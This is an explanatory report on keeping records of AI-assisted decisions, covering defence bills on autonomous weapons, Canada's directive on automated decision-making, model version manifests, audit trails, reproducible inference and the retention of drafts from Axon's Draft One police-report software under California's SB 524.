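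The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic" and let people supervise them and intervene. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

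Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, has a fuller clause on records. It would require systems to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after the engagement. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable". That limit may be sensible for a drone that might not come back, but a department short of storage or money could also use it as an excuse to keep fewer records.

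Four days later, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act). Its records clause uses nearly the same words but leaves out "relevant" and the qualification about practicability. It requires the "creation and ongoing maintenance" of the records, and it adds the officer the department has designated as accountable.

In the flood example, "target selection data" would be the gauge readings and the forecast, and "human operator actions" would include the acceptance at 02:14. In Kelly's bill, "decision logic" almost certainly means the machine's logic rather than the officer's reasoning, because the preceding clause lists "weapon system status and decision logic" as information that operators need to understand the system. Neither bill's records clause requires a record of why the operator acted, so a file with the targeting data, the system's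 reasoning and a line reading "accepted" could plausibly satisfy either one.

Both clauses are also written for reviews that follow an engagement. If a commander follows a system's advice and holds fire, and the people who needed protection are then attacked, there may be no engagement to review. The decision to leave 4,000 people in their homes was of this kind. Kelly's bill partly covers the opposite case, because its incident repository would collect reports of systems selecting the wrong target even if nobody fired.

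### Whose name goes in the record

Of these US texts, only the HALO Act would clearly put a senior person on record, but that person may not be the one an investigator wants. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon system. That officer must be accountable "for each engagement or class of engagements". In the flood example, the equivalent could be the regional director, named in advance for every forecast that winter, even though the incident commander confirmed the advice at 02:20.

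Naming the senior officer prevents an organisation from leaving all the blame with the operator. But the record also needs to name whoever approved the action itself, and the clause covers that person only if they count as a "human operator". A commander who approved the action might not count, because the HALO Act refers to commanders and human operators separately in several places.

The measures also differ in which systems they cover. The HALO Act's duties apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI for tasks such as generating, ranking or recommending targets or courses of action. They might not cover a targeting program that runs on an analyst's computer and isn't part of any weapon. Kelly's wording is broader, covering any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the House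 Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

Other bills would require approval but not necessarily evidence of it. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal would require senior defence officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. An approval given over the phone would presumably meet that requirement, but it might leave no record for a reviewer to check a year later.

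### What the bills would do about an update

The flood service began using a new model the day before the flood. The bills differ a lot on what they would require after a comparable change to a weapon.

Under the HALO Act, approval of a system wouldn't cover a variant with materially different algorithms. The department would need a new analysis, review and risk assessment before developing the variant and again before fielding it. Kelly's bill would require retesting after any significant software update to systems that can select and engage targets without human supervision.

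The Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, treats a verification as valid for three years and extends it to any "substantially similar variant". It also requires appropriate testing of later changes, so the update wouldn't necessarily escape scrutiny. But the update could go live under an approval that senior officials had signed two years earlier for a different version. If the regional director asked who authorised the update, the answer would be those officials, which would be accurate but of little use. The bill also allows an under secretary to waive an updated legal review temporarily, for longer than a year, in response to a real-world conflict. An investigator would need to see that waiver alongside the original approval.

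"Materially", "significant" and "substantially similar" leave someone to judge how big a change is. None of the three passages requires each output to be labelled with the version that produced it, so a reviewer could learn that the department had approved version 5 and still not know whether version 5 was running. If someone decides that an update is too small to need a review, the record should also include that decision and the person's name.

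The HALO Act has two provisions that would help people during an operation. One requires timely feedback to operators on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". At 02:10, that would be a warning that the gauge had stopped changing. The other requires senior officials to verify, before fielding, that a system provides "secure logging to enable traceability". This check is part of an advance review that the bill doesn't require for semi-autonomous weapons that can't operate autonomously. With those weapons, a person chooses the target and AI may only advise. The duty to keep records would still apply to them, but nobody would have to do this check on the logging.

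Checking also takes staff. The committee's draft relies on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that systems work as expected, but the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Where the US proposals stand

None of these clauses was law by early December 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July. The Senate never passed the committee's version, because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran, but staff still began reconciling the two texts in September. The firm thought the bill would likely become law, probably after negotiators had removed or changed various partisan House provisions.

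Eastland then reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders expected to release the final package within days. Her article is about chip exports and doesn't mention the records clause, so it doesn't show whether the clause survived.

Anyone checking the final law should look beyond the clause on target selection. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* also includes a records retention requirement (section 929), "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs (section 1650) and an AI "functional bill of materials" (section 1652). The headings don't show what these sections require, or even whether section 929 concerns AI, but a retention period or a list of model components would probably appear there.

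### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) applies to federal departments whose systems make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, from level I (reversible and brief effects) to level IV (irreversible and perpetual effects). The duties increase with the level. At levels III and IV, for instance, a human must make the final decision.

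The directive also requires departments to document their decisions and to give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why those decisions were made. If a department uses proprietary software, it must obtain and keep all released versions. An investigator could then examine the version of the model used for a decision, provided that another part of the record showed which version that was.

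The directive doesn't cover a district flood service, and an evacuation isn't the sort of administrative decision it was written for. Its approach would still suit the service well, because its scale of impact is based on how bad the consequences could be and whether anyone can undo them. With people asleep below a rising river, the impact would fairly clearly rate high. Under the EU Act, by contrast, the test is whether a use is on a list, and flood forecasting might not be.

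The assessment rates a system in advance, so it doesn't account for stakes that change from night to night. The same model's advice might affect a car park on Monday and 4,000 people on Tuesday. A service that borrows the idea should let the duty officer or the commander raise the level for a single decision. That night's record would then have to include fuller reasons and be kept for longer.

### The fields that the rules leave out

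The table shows what the main rules and proposals require in the record of an individual decision. "Not specified" means the provisions on records and review don't specifically require the item, although a general phrase might cover it.

| Rule or proposal | Model version | Human reason | Approver's name | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems generally | In the technical documentation; not specified for each log | Not specified | Not specified | At least six months for logs |
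| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | As above | Not specified | People who verified the match | At least six months for logs |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Kelly's bill (proposed) | Not specified | Not specified; operator's actions only | Not specified | Not specified |
| HALO Act (proposed) | Not specified | Not specified; operator's actions only | Designated commander, who may not be the approver | "Ongoing maintenance", with no period in the records clause |
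| Canada's directive | Department keeps released versions of proprietary software | Explanation to the person affected | Not specified | No period of its own |

These texts most consistently omit any requirement to record the official's reason for a decision. Canada's directive comes closest, but it requires an explanation for the person affected rather than a note the official made at the time. None of the others requires a reason at all. A plausible cause is that most of these texts regulate systems, and a legislator can order a manufacturer to build a logging function but can't order it to make duty officers candid about their reasons.

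The rules cover the model version a little better, because those of the EU and Canada preserve information about versions, but neither set expressly links a version to a particular output. The gap in retention is the easiest for an organisation to fill, since it only has to choose a period longer than the legal minimum and pay for the storage.

These rules help outside reviewers most. Senior authorities get some use from the rules on testing and approval, but incident commanders get very little. Of the provisions here, only the HALO Act's feedback on data quality would warn anyone about a stuck gauge before the decision. That warning would go to the operator, and the commander would hear about it only if the operator passed it on.

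## Identifying the model version behind an output

Since the EU and Canadian rules don't tie versions to outputs, the organisation itself has to record which version produced each output. The supplier can replace any part of the product and keep the name, so the product name on the duty officer's screen doesn't identify the version. A version number is better, but it often covers only one component. An investigator who knows that the flood service was running forecasting model 3.2 still doesn't know what threshold or warning settings were in force.

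A version manifest lists every component that shaped an output: the model, instructions, data sources, settings and filters. The service can save a new manifest each time a component changes and put the current manifest's number in each forecast's record, so it doesn't need to store the whole list with every forecast.

### What goes into the manifest

Suppose the flood system has two main parts. A forecasting model, which the service runs on its own computers, turns gauge readings and rainfall data into a probability. A language model, which the service rents from an outside provider, turns that probability into the short summary on the duty officer's screen.

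The manifest has to identify both models. The forecasting model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are in a file, so the service can compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash is safer than the version number, since somebody can easily install the wrong file under the right name. The service has no access to the rented model's weights, so it can only record the provider's identifier for a fixed version, which often includes a date, and any identifier the provider sends back with the answer.

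System instructions are the standing text that a language model receives before each request. An instruction to describe anything under the threshold as "low risk" could explain the message that reached the regional director at 02:45, and nobody would find it by examining the model's weights. The manifest should contain the full text or point to a copy that the service holds. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but in June 2026 it announced that it would end this on 30 November. A customer who had recorded only the stored prompt's identifier would need to copy the text before then.

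If the system looks up documents, such as a district's evacuation procedure, the manifest needs the version of each document and of the search index, because rebuilding the index can change which passage the system retrieves from the same document. The manifest also needs the version of each tool, meaning any other program the system calls. If a new version of the gauge feed reported centimetres instead of metres, it could ruin a forecast without any change to the model.

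Decision thresholds are often stored in a settings file outside the model, where they are easy to change and to forget. Sampling settings control how a language model picks each next word. The main one is temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, and higher values allow more variety. Filters remove bad inputs, block unsuitable outputs or raise warnings. The last entry is the software build, which covers the program that connects the parts and the engine that runs the models.

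Here is the flood system's manifest on either side of the previous day's update.

| Item | Before the update | After the update | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Flood Adviser | Flood Adviser | No |
| Forecasting model | 3.1, with hash of weights | 3.2, with hash of weights | **Yes** |
| Language model for summaries | Provider's "latest" version | Provider's "latest" version | **Unknown** |
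| System instructions | Text 12 | Text 12 | No |
| Documents and index | Evacuation procedure 7, December index | Evacuation procedure 7, December index | No |
| Tools | Gauge feed 2.0, rainfall feed 1.4 | Gauge feed 2.0, rainfall feed 1.4 | No |
| Evacuation threshold | 40% | 40% | No |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 | No |
| Gauge filter | Warn after 60 minutes without change | Warn after 180 minutes without change | **Yes** |
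| Software build | 881 | 884 | **Yes** |

An investigator would probably want to ask about the gauge filter line first. The gauge froze at 23:50, so the old setting would have produced a warning at 00:50, well before the forecast. The new setting wouldn't have produced one until 02:50, half an hour after the commander confirmed. There may have been a good reason for the change, since a calm river can stay level for an hour and officers soon ignore a warning that is usually false. But if the service had recorded only "forecasting model updated to 3.2", nobody would know that the filter setting had changed.

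The threshold is 40% in both columns, but its effect may still have changed. Suppose the old model overestimated the risk, so that when it gave a 40% chance, floods followed only 30% of the time. Staff who acted at 40% were then acting at an actual risk of 30%. If the new model corrects this error, it will give a 30% chance on the same kind of night, and the system will advise leaving people at home when the old version would have advised evacuation. The better forecast has made the advice less cautious, although nobody changed the threshold. Reviewers could catch this if the manifest included the date when somebody last checked the threshold against the model in use.

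### An audit trail for changes and approvals

A manifest describes the system at one moment, but the regional director also needs to know who approved each change from one manifest to the next. The audit-trail design by Ojewale and colleagues puts those approvals in the same record as the technical changes.

The design relies on emitters, small pieces of code that attach to existing software and log events as structured entries. Emitters in the training software record when a training run starts and ends, what data and code it used, and the model's evaluation scores. Emitters in the deployment software record when a version goes live, when more users get access to it, and when somebody changes a setting such as a prompt template. Once the system is in use, other emitters record requests and answers, triggered filters, signs of performance drift, and incidents.

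All entries share core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A reviewer can use these identifiers to link entries from departments that don't communicate with each other.

People write three further types of entry:

- An approval authorises something, such as releasing a version or extending it to more users.
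- A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation states that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete.

Each approval needs a rationale, a scope, an owner, any conditions, and links to supporting documents. In the flood case, a reviewer might find an approval for model 3.2 just before the entry for its release, but no approval beside the entry for the gauge filter. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a sector could make some entries compulsory, so that a high-risk system could not be deployed without an approval whose scope covers the deployment.

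The entries go into an append-only store, so staff can add entries but not edit them. Each entry contains a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point. An auditor can use the interface to recheck the chain, list every entry for one model or deployment in chronological order, compare two periods, and export a selection with its hashes. The system can also log these exports. An organisation that won't share its raw logs can give others a signed pointer to an entry and a few harmless fields, which might suit the flood system's supplier.

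Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a small open-source Python library. It attaches to a common model-training tool through one extra argument, and to a web server through a layer that receives each request and response. A command-line program prompts the approver for a reason and writes it to the same file as the technical events. A verifier rechecks the chain of entries and reports the position of the first one that doesn't match.

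This shows that the parts can be added to ordinary tools with little new code. The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements. No organisation used the library in live work, and no auditor tried to answer a question with it. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of both. They did not build confidentiality into the prototype's store, and they accept that a trail can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another.

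In the prototype's training example, the developer types in the model's identifier, so if a colleague swaps the weights and keeps the old label, the trail will record the wrong model name even though its hashes are valid. The full design allows for a checksum of the model, which a flood service should require. The prototype's web-server layer stores hashes of each request and response, with at most a short preview of the text. A hash can confirm that a saved summary is genuine, but it can't be used to recover a lost one.

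### Aliases that move and models that retire

The "unknown" in the manifest comes from the provider's alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of releasing it, according to its *Models overview*. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that switch automatically when a new stable version appears. A duty officer could get summaries from two different models in one shift, and the service's log would contain the same name for both.

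A model name with a number in it may not identify the version that produced an output either. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, includes a notice that requests for version 1.1 of a video model would automatically go to version 1.2 from 3 December 2026. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a monitoring service's summary, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them.

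Staff can also mistake a fixed version for an alias. Anthropic's newer model names look like aliases because they have no date, but Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind each name stays the same for the lifetime of the name. Staff can't tell a fixed version from an alias by its name alone, so they have to check each provider's rules.

A fixed version also stays available only until the provider retires it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so a model can disappear from one platform before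 another.

Requests to Anthropic's models fail once the models are retired. Google Cloud permanently deactivates retired versions, and requests to them typically return an error. If a provider announced a retirement the day after a January flood, the language model could be unavailable by March under Anthropic's minimum notice period or by July under OpenAI's usual one. In either case, an inquiry that opened in September would be too late to query it.

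In practice, models usually last longer than the notice periods, though not always by much. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025 in its identifier, on 5 August 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, along with the undated name "gpt-5". Not all customers had understood that the undated name would go too. In a forum post titled *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the undated name for the smaller GPT-5 mini would keep working after its dated version shut down and, if so, which model it would then refer to.

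OpenAI may, however, sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. A flood inquiry couldn't count on either unless the service had arranged it in advance.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now returns an error. An investigator replaying a request from an old manifest that records "temperature 0" would have to leave that setting out, so the replay would not use quite the same settings as the original.

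### Different outputs from the same settings

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the recorded model version again to see whether the output recurs. The output can differ even when the model is still available and every setting matches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is the best-known demonstration of this.

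Its researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so each answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

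Both are true, so the first difference did no harm. But each token a language model generates depends on everything before it, so one early change can lead to quite different sentences later.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same with the second 4, and ends at 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

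Thinking Machines Lab found that a server can give different results for the same request mainly because batch sizes vary, not because a chip's parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. The server handles requests from many users in batches, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control what others send.

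Replaying a request may produce a different output if the load on the provider's servers has changed. On the night of a flood, several emergency services may be sending requests to the same provider, while an investigator will probably try the replay at a quieter time. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that, with one widely used engine, load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or about 2.5%.

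The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds under normal settings took 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with an improved version. The fix also doesn't carry over to different equipment, because another chip or another version of the underlying software may still round differently.

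### Reproducible inference in 2026

Two popular open-source engines for language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes designed to make inference (running a trained model to get an output) repeatable. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which its developers have tested it.

Early methods for making answers repeatable slowed shared servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. It instead generates text at normal speed, checks it against a reference result, and goes back when the two differ. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. It doesn't guarantee the same answer across different batch sizes, so an investigator would have to know the batch size used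 when the output was produced.

The slowdown from making output repeatable now seems to be shrinking quickly. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already give repeatable results, and that results vary because the engine switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system holds constant the values that control the switching. On two models, each spread over four graphics processors, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own repeatable modes.

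There is less agreement on whether the repeatable modes work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began the same way. They define inference as deterministic only if none of this affects the result, and they tested for it by comparing the model's raw next-token scores bit by bit under such variations. Three of the four repeatable configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category of test with Gemma 3 4B.

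vLLM's list of tested models includes the Llama 3.1 series but not Gemma 3, so the failures don't contradict the documentation. They do mean that a service should test its own model on its own machines rather than assume that a mode called "deterministic" will make replay work.

Qin and colleagues also built an engine and used formal proofs to verify most of its design. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it ran more slowly than the ordinary modes. Such an engine could still repeat a wrong answer exactly, since their definition of determinism doesn't require correct output.

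These results affect how much the manifest has to contain. Ojewale and colleagues want a trail to record enough configuration to explain a system's behaviour, but they don't think it needs every low-level setting. That is reasonable for finding out that somebody changed the gauge filter, but an exact replay needs much more. According to *Detent*, the output depends on the prompt, the random seed, the model's code and weights, the engine's build, the type of processor, how the work was divided between processors, and the values that determine which kernel is used.

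All of these methods also require control over the server, so a flood service that rents its language model can't switch them on. The methods don't cover every kind of output. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found the same dependence on batches in image-generation models, but identified no equivalent fix that anyone had evaluated for them.

### Keeping a copy or keeping the ability to replay

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repetition as an engineering problem that people can solve with enough resources, and asks which parts of a system need it for a given purpose. For a decision record, which parts need it depends on what the reviewer wants to find out.

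A full copy of the output is enough to establish what people had in front of them. To settle whether the duty officer's summary included the words "low risk", the service should produce the summary as it appeared at 02:10. Neither a replay nor a regenerated view can replace that copy. A copy also remains available after the model is retired, and a page of text costs almost nothing to store.

A copy can't show what would have happened under other conditions. To find out whether a working gauge would have raised the forecast to 40%, somebody has to run a corrected reading through model 3.2. Comparing the old and new versions on the same night's data requires both models to be in working order. For these purposes, a replay can differ slightly from the original, such as 30.001% instead of 30%, although a tiny difference could matter if the forecast were right at the threshold.

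Replay can also help to check whether a saved copy is genuine. If model 3.2 gives 30% again from the same inputs, the saved forecast is probably genuine. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering, at least for a language model without a repeatable mode. In the Feynman experiment, "New York City" appeared in 8 answers out of 1,000. If that rate held, the chance of not seeing it in another 100 runs would be 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. An investigator who got "Queens" every time might wrongly suspect that somebody had altered a saved answer of "New York City".

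So the flood service should treat its two models differently. For the forecasting model, it should keep the weights, the software build and each night's inputs, because the decision rested on the forecast and an investigator will want to rerun it with changes. For the language model, a copy of each summary and of everything sent to produce it is probably enough, as long as the model only puts the forecast into words. If the language model recommended whether to evacuate, those copies would not be enough, and the service would have a strong reason to use an open-weight model on its own servers, where it controls the model's retirement date and the kernels.

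A service that has to use a rented model can still run some replays before the model is retired. After any serious incident, it should look up the retirement date straight away and run the important variations before then, repeating each one enough times to see how much the answers vary. Because the software and processors around archived models change, running one old case through each archived version every year would show whether replay still works before an inquiry depends on it.

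## Keeping what the system was given, what it showed and the reasons it gave

An archived model is of little use to an investigator without the data that went into it. In the flood forecast, a faulty gauge can appear to be working even if each reading is saved accurately with a time beside it, such as "1.82 m, 02:05". A frozen gauge can keep sending the same number every five minutes with a new time stamp, so a recent message may contain an old measurement.

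### Inputs and their ages

The table shows three inputs that the forecasting model might have used at 02:10.

| Input | Value used | Source | Time on the entry | What the time hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River level at the bridge | 1.82 m | Another agency's gauge | 02:05 | The value last changed at 23:50 |
| Rain expected by 06:00 | 22 mm | Weather service | 02:00, when the system downloaded it | The weather service issued the forecast at 18:00 |
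| Soil moisture | 71% | Flood service's own sensor | 02:10 | The sensor failed in November, and the software filled in a monthly average |

All three look recent, but none is. The record therefore needs to include when each input was measured or issued, when the system received it, and when its value last changed. It must also mark any value that the software estimated, because an investigator would otherwise mistake 71% for a measurement.

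The service should store the values themselves, not just a link to the agency's database, because agencies that run river gauges often correct their readings afterwards. An investigator who follows the link in September might see corrected readings that show the river rising steadily from midnight, and wonder why everyone ignored the rise.

### The screen at 02:10

"30%" and "no evacuation advised" came from the same forecast, but a commander could reasonably act differently on each. Suppose that of every 100 forecasts below the 40% threshold, 95 give a 2% chance of flooding and five give 30%. A commander who hears only "no evacuation advised" can't tell which kind of night it is, and the best estimate is the average:

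0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

If this commander thinks it is worth waking people when the chance of a flood is above 20%, leaving them in bed is sensible at 3.4% and a mistake at 30%. An inquiry that has the model's output but no copy of the screen may conclude that the commander disregarded a 30% chance. If the file holds only the advice, a commander who did see the 30% could just as easily claim not to have known.

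Other parts of the display can have a similar effect. A green banner for everything under the threshold makes 30% look like 2%. If the screen lists twenty districts by population, a small one with a high probability may be out of sight near the bottom until somebody scrolls. A line reading "confidence: 90%" might mean that nine gauges in ten are reporting, but a tired officer could think the system is 90% sure there will be no flood. If the gauge chart is behind a tab, the service can truthfully tell an inquiry that the officer had access to it, even if the officer never opened it.

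A screenshot preserves the colours, order and wording, but it's hard to search and can't show what was in tabs that weren't open. The service should therefore also save the underlying values and a list of which panels the officer opened and when. Screen size also affects what the officer sees, since a warning that fits on a control-room monitor may be below the bottom edge of a phone screen.

### Draft One and the missing draft

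AI-drafted police reports are a well-documented example of an organisation keeping the final human version of a document but not the machine's version. Draft One is made by Axon, a US company that also makes body cameras and Tasers. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, but doesn't use the video, and a language model turns the transcript into a first draft with bracketed gaps for missing details. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or pastes it into the force's own records system.

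The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, investigated the product using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, unless the officer had submitted the report through Axon's own records system, which kept the submitted version. Nobody could later tell which sentences the software had written or, if an officer generated several drafts, whether it had interpreted the audio differently each time. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors.

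Draft One's logs showed only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and staff could search for the words "draft one".

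Axon replied, in a statement for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), that it had designed Draft One to mirror the existing process, in which police keep only the final, approved report and not the earlier edits. It added that an unalterable audit trail recorded every use of the product, that reports carried a disclaimer by default, and that agencies had recently become able to export usage figures for each officer.

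The two accounts are mostly compatible. Axon's audit trail can prove that an officer used the software, and EFF complained that it couldn't show what the software wrote. They disagree about what kind of document the first draft is. Another Axon manager compared it to the drafts an officer makes in a word processor, which nobody has to save. EFF answered that a word processor has one author, while Draft One's text comes from Axon's software and then from the officer. Axon's comparison is reasonable for the officer's own edits but much weaker for the first draft, which the officer didn't write and which may be the only evidence of how the software interpreted the recording.

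That interpretation can go badly wrong. In Heber City, Utah, Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog after picking up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, as Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*. The officer caught the mistake. Fradella and White's *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (2026) describes a more worrying error. In an Australian test on a past case, Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording she had said there were no threats. Unlike the frog, this error would look plausible in a finished report, and a reader would have to go back to the recording to find it.

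### What Axon now keeps

Axon has since added a way to keep the drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the company planned to release it in December 2025 in response to new laws, for US agencies only. The setting is off by default so that agencies can first update their policies. When an agency turns it on, the system saves the generated text before the officer starts editing. It doesn't save intermediate edited versions.

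The saved draft also differs from what the officer worked on. Agencies can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. The software adds these sentences, along with any header or footer, after generating the draft, so the saved copy doesn't contain them. A reviewer would have to find out how the agency had set up the software that day to know whether the officer had to look for planted errors.

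A bigger gap is that the system doesn't store the extra details officers can type or dictate before generating a draft. The audit trail shows only that the officer provided some. Officers can even have the software write a report from these details alone, without any recording.

EFF gives the example of a report containing the phrase "the subject made a threatening gesture". Suppose the phrase is in the saved draft. Draft One can't detect gestures, so either somebody described one aloud on the recording, the officer put it in the notes, or the software made it up. If a reviewer checks the recording and finds no mention of a gesture, they can't tell from the draft whether the phrase came from the officer or the software, because the notes are gone.

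Some of the controls are also weak evidence that an officer read the draft. An agency can require officers to change at least 10% of the words. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* reports that officers in Warren, Michigan, have to write that share themselves. But Axon counts moving words as changing them, so an officer could apparently meet the requirement for a 400-word draft by moving one 40-word paragraph, without correcting anything.

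The log can show more about how officers get a draft. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest. Each time an officer requests a draft, the log records the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest. A supervisor can therefore see when the software blocked a request and the officer then changed the description to get a draft.

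### What SB 524 requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the Penal Code, has required police agencies to have a policy on official reports written wholly or partly with AI. Under the policy, each such report must name every AI program used and prominently state that AI was used. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

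The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under the law, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, presumably so that a lawyer can't treat the software's mistakes as the officer's claims.

The agency must also keep an audit trail for the same period, but the trail has to identify only the person who used the AI and any footage used. The law doesn't require a list of edits, the officer's notes or the model version. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written just before the final vote, notes that amendments had narrowed the audit trail. It also quotes the bill's author complaining that readers had "no way to know what version is being used". The final law addresses only part of that complaint, because it requires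 the program's name but not its version.

A California agency that uses Draft One has to turn on draft retention or save the drafts some other way. Another setting deletes each saved draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on. If the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, that setting would destroy drafts that the law requires it to keep. Axon's guide warns agencies in this position to leave the setting off.

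When the bill became law, EFF said that first drafts would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors easily see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. This is largely true if the software worked only from the recording. If the officer also supplied notes, a sentence in the draft may state the officer's facts in the software's words.

### Who can check what

The several people who handle an AI-drafted report after the officer signs it can't rely on its style to tell who wrote it. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) describes a study in which 92 senior police officers tried to identify AI-assisted reports and did no better than chance. They rated those reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. These ratings were only impressions of accuracy, though, and a supervisor couldn't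 use a lower average rating to find the false sentence in a particular report.

The table assumes that the recording still exists and that each reader can obtain the draft. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the draft but doesn't itself specify when they must give it to the defence.

| Reader | With the machine's draft | With only the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Can show which errors they corrected and which phrases the software introduced | Has to remember, perhaps a year later |
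| Supervisor | Can compare the draft, the report and the recording, and notice officers who change almost nothing | Can compare the report with the recording, but can't see how much the officer corrected |
| Prosecutor | Can ask the officer to confirm the sentences they left unchanged, before relying on them | Has to ask about the whole report |
| Defence | Can question the officer about particular additions, deletions and uncorrected errors | Can point to conflicts with the recording, but can't test a claim that the software caused them |
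| Court | Can judge how much of the wording came from the software | Has the officer's signature and perhaps a general disclosure |

A saved AI draft can protect an officer as well as expose them. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told a conference that agencies should be able to prove how a report was created, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). He also warned that officers who have checked dozens of accurate drafts may stop reading them closely. A supervisor could look for this by using the saved drafts to track how much each officer edits them over time, although few edits might also mean that the drafts were good.

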